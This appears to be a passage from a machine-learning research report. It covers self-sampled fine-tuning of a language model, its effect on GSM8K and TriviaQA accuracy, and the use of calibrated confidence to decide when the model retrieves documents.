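The remedy relies on the model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, probably because those solutions use a different style of reasoning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the model raised it to 94.6%. On TriviaQA without documents, however, the method lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

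Another experiment tested whether better confidence helps a model decide when to look something up. The model answered each TriviaQA question from memory, then retrieved documents if its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the model retrieved documents only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.75 percentage points of accuracy, almost as much as the 19.75 points from retrieving documents every time.

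The fine-tuned model's advantage was much smaller at low retrieval rates. It gained 8.3 points by retrieving documents for 19% of questions, while the starting model gained 7.9 points by retrieving them for 22%. The main benefit of SFT in this test was letting developers choose how often the system retrieved documents.
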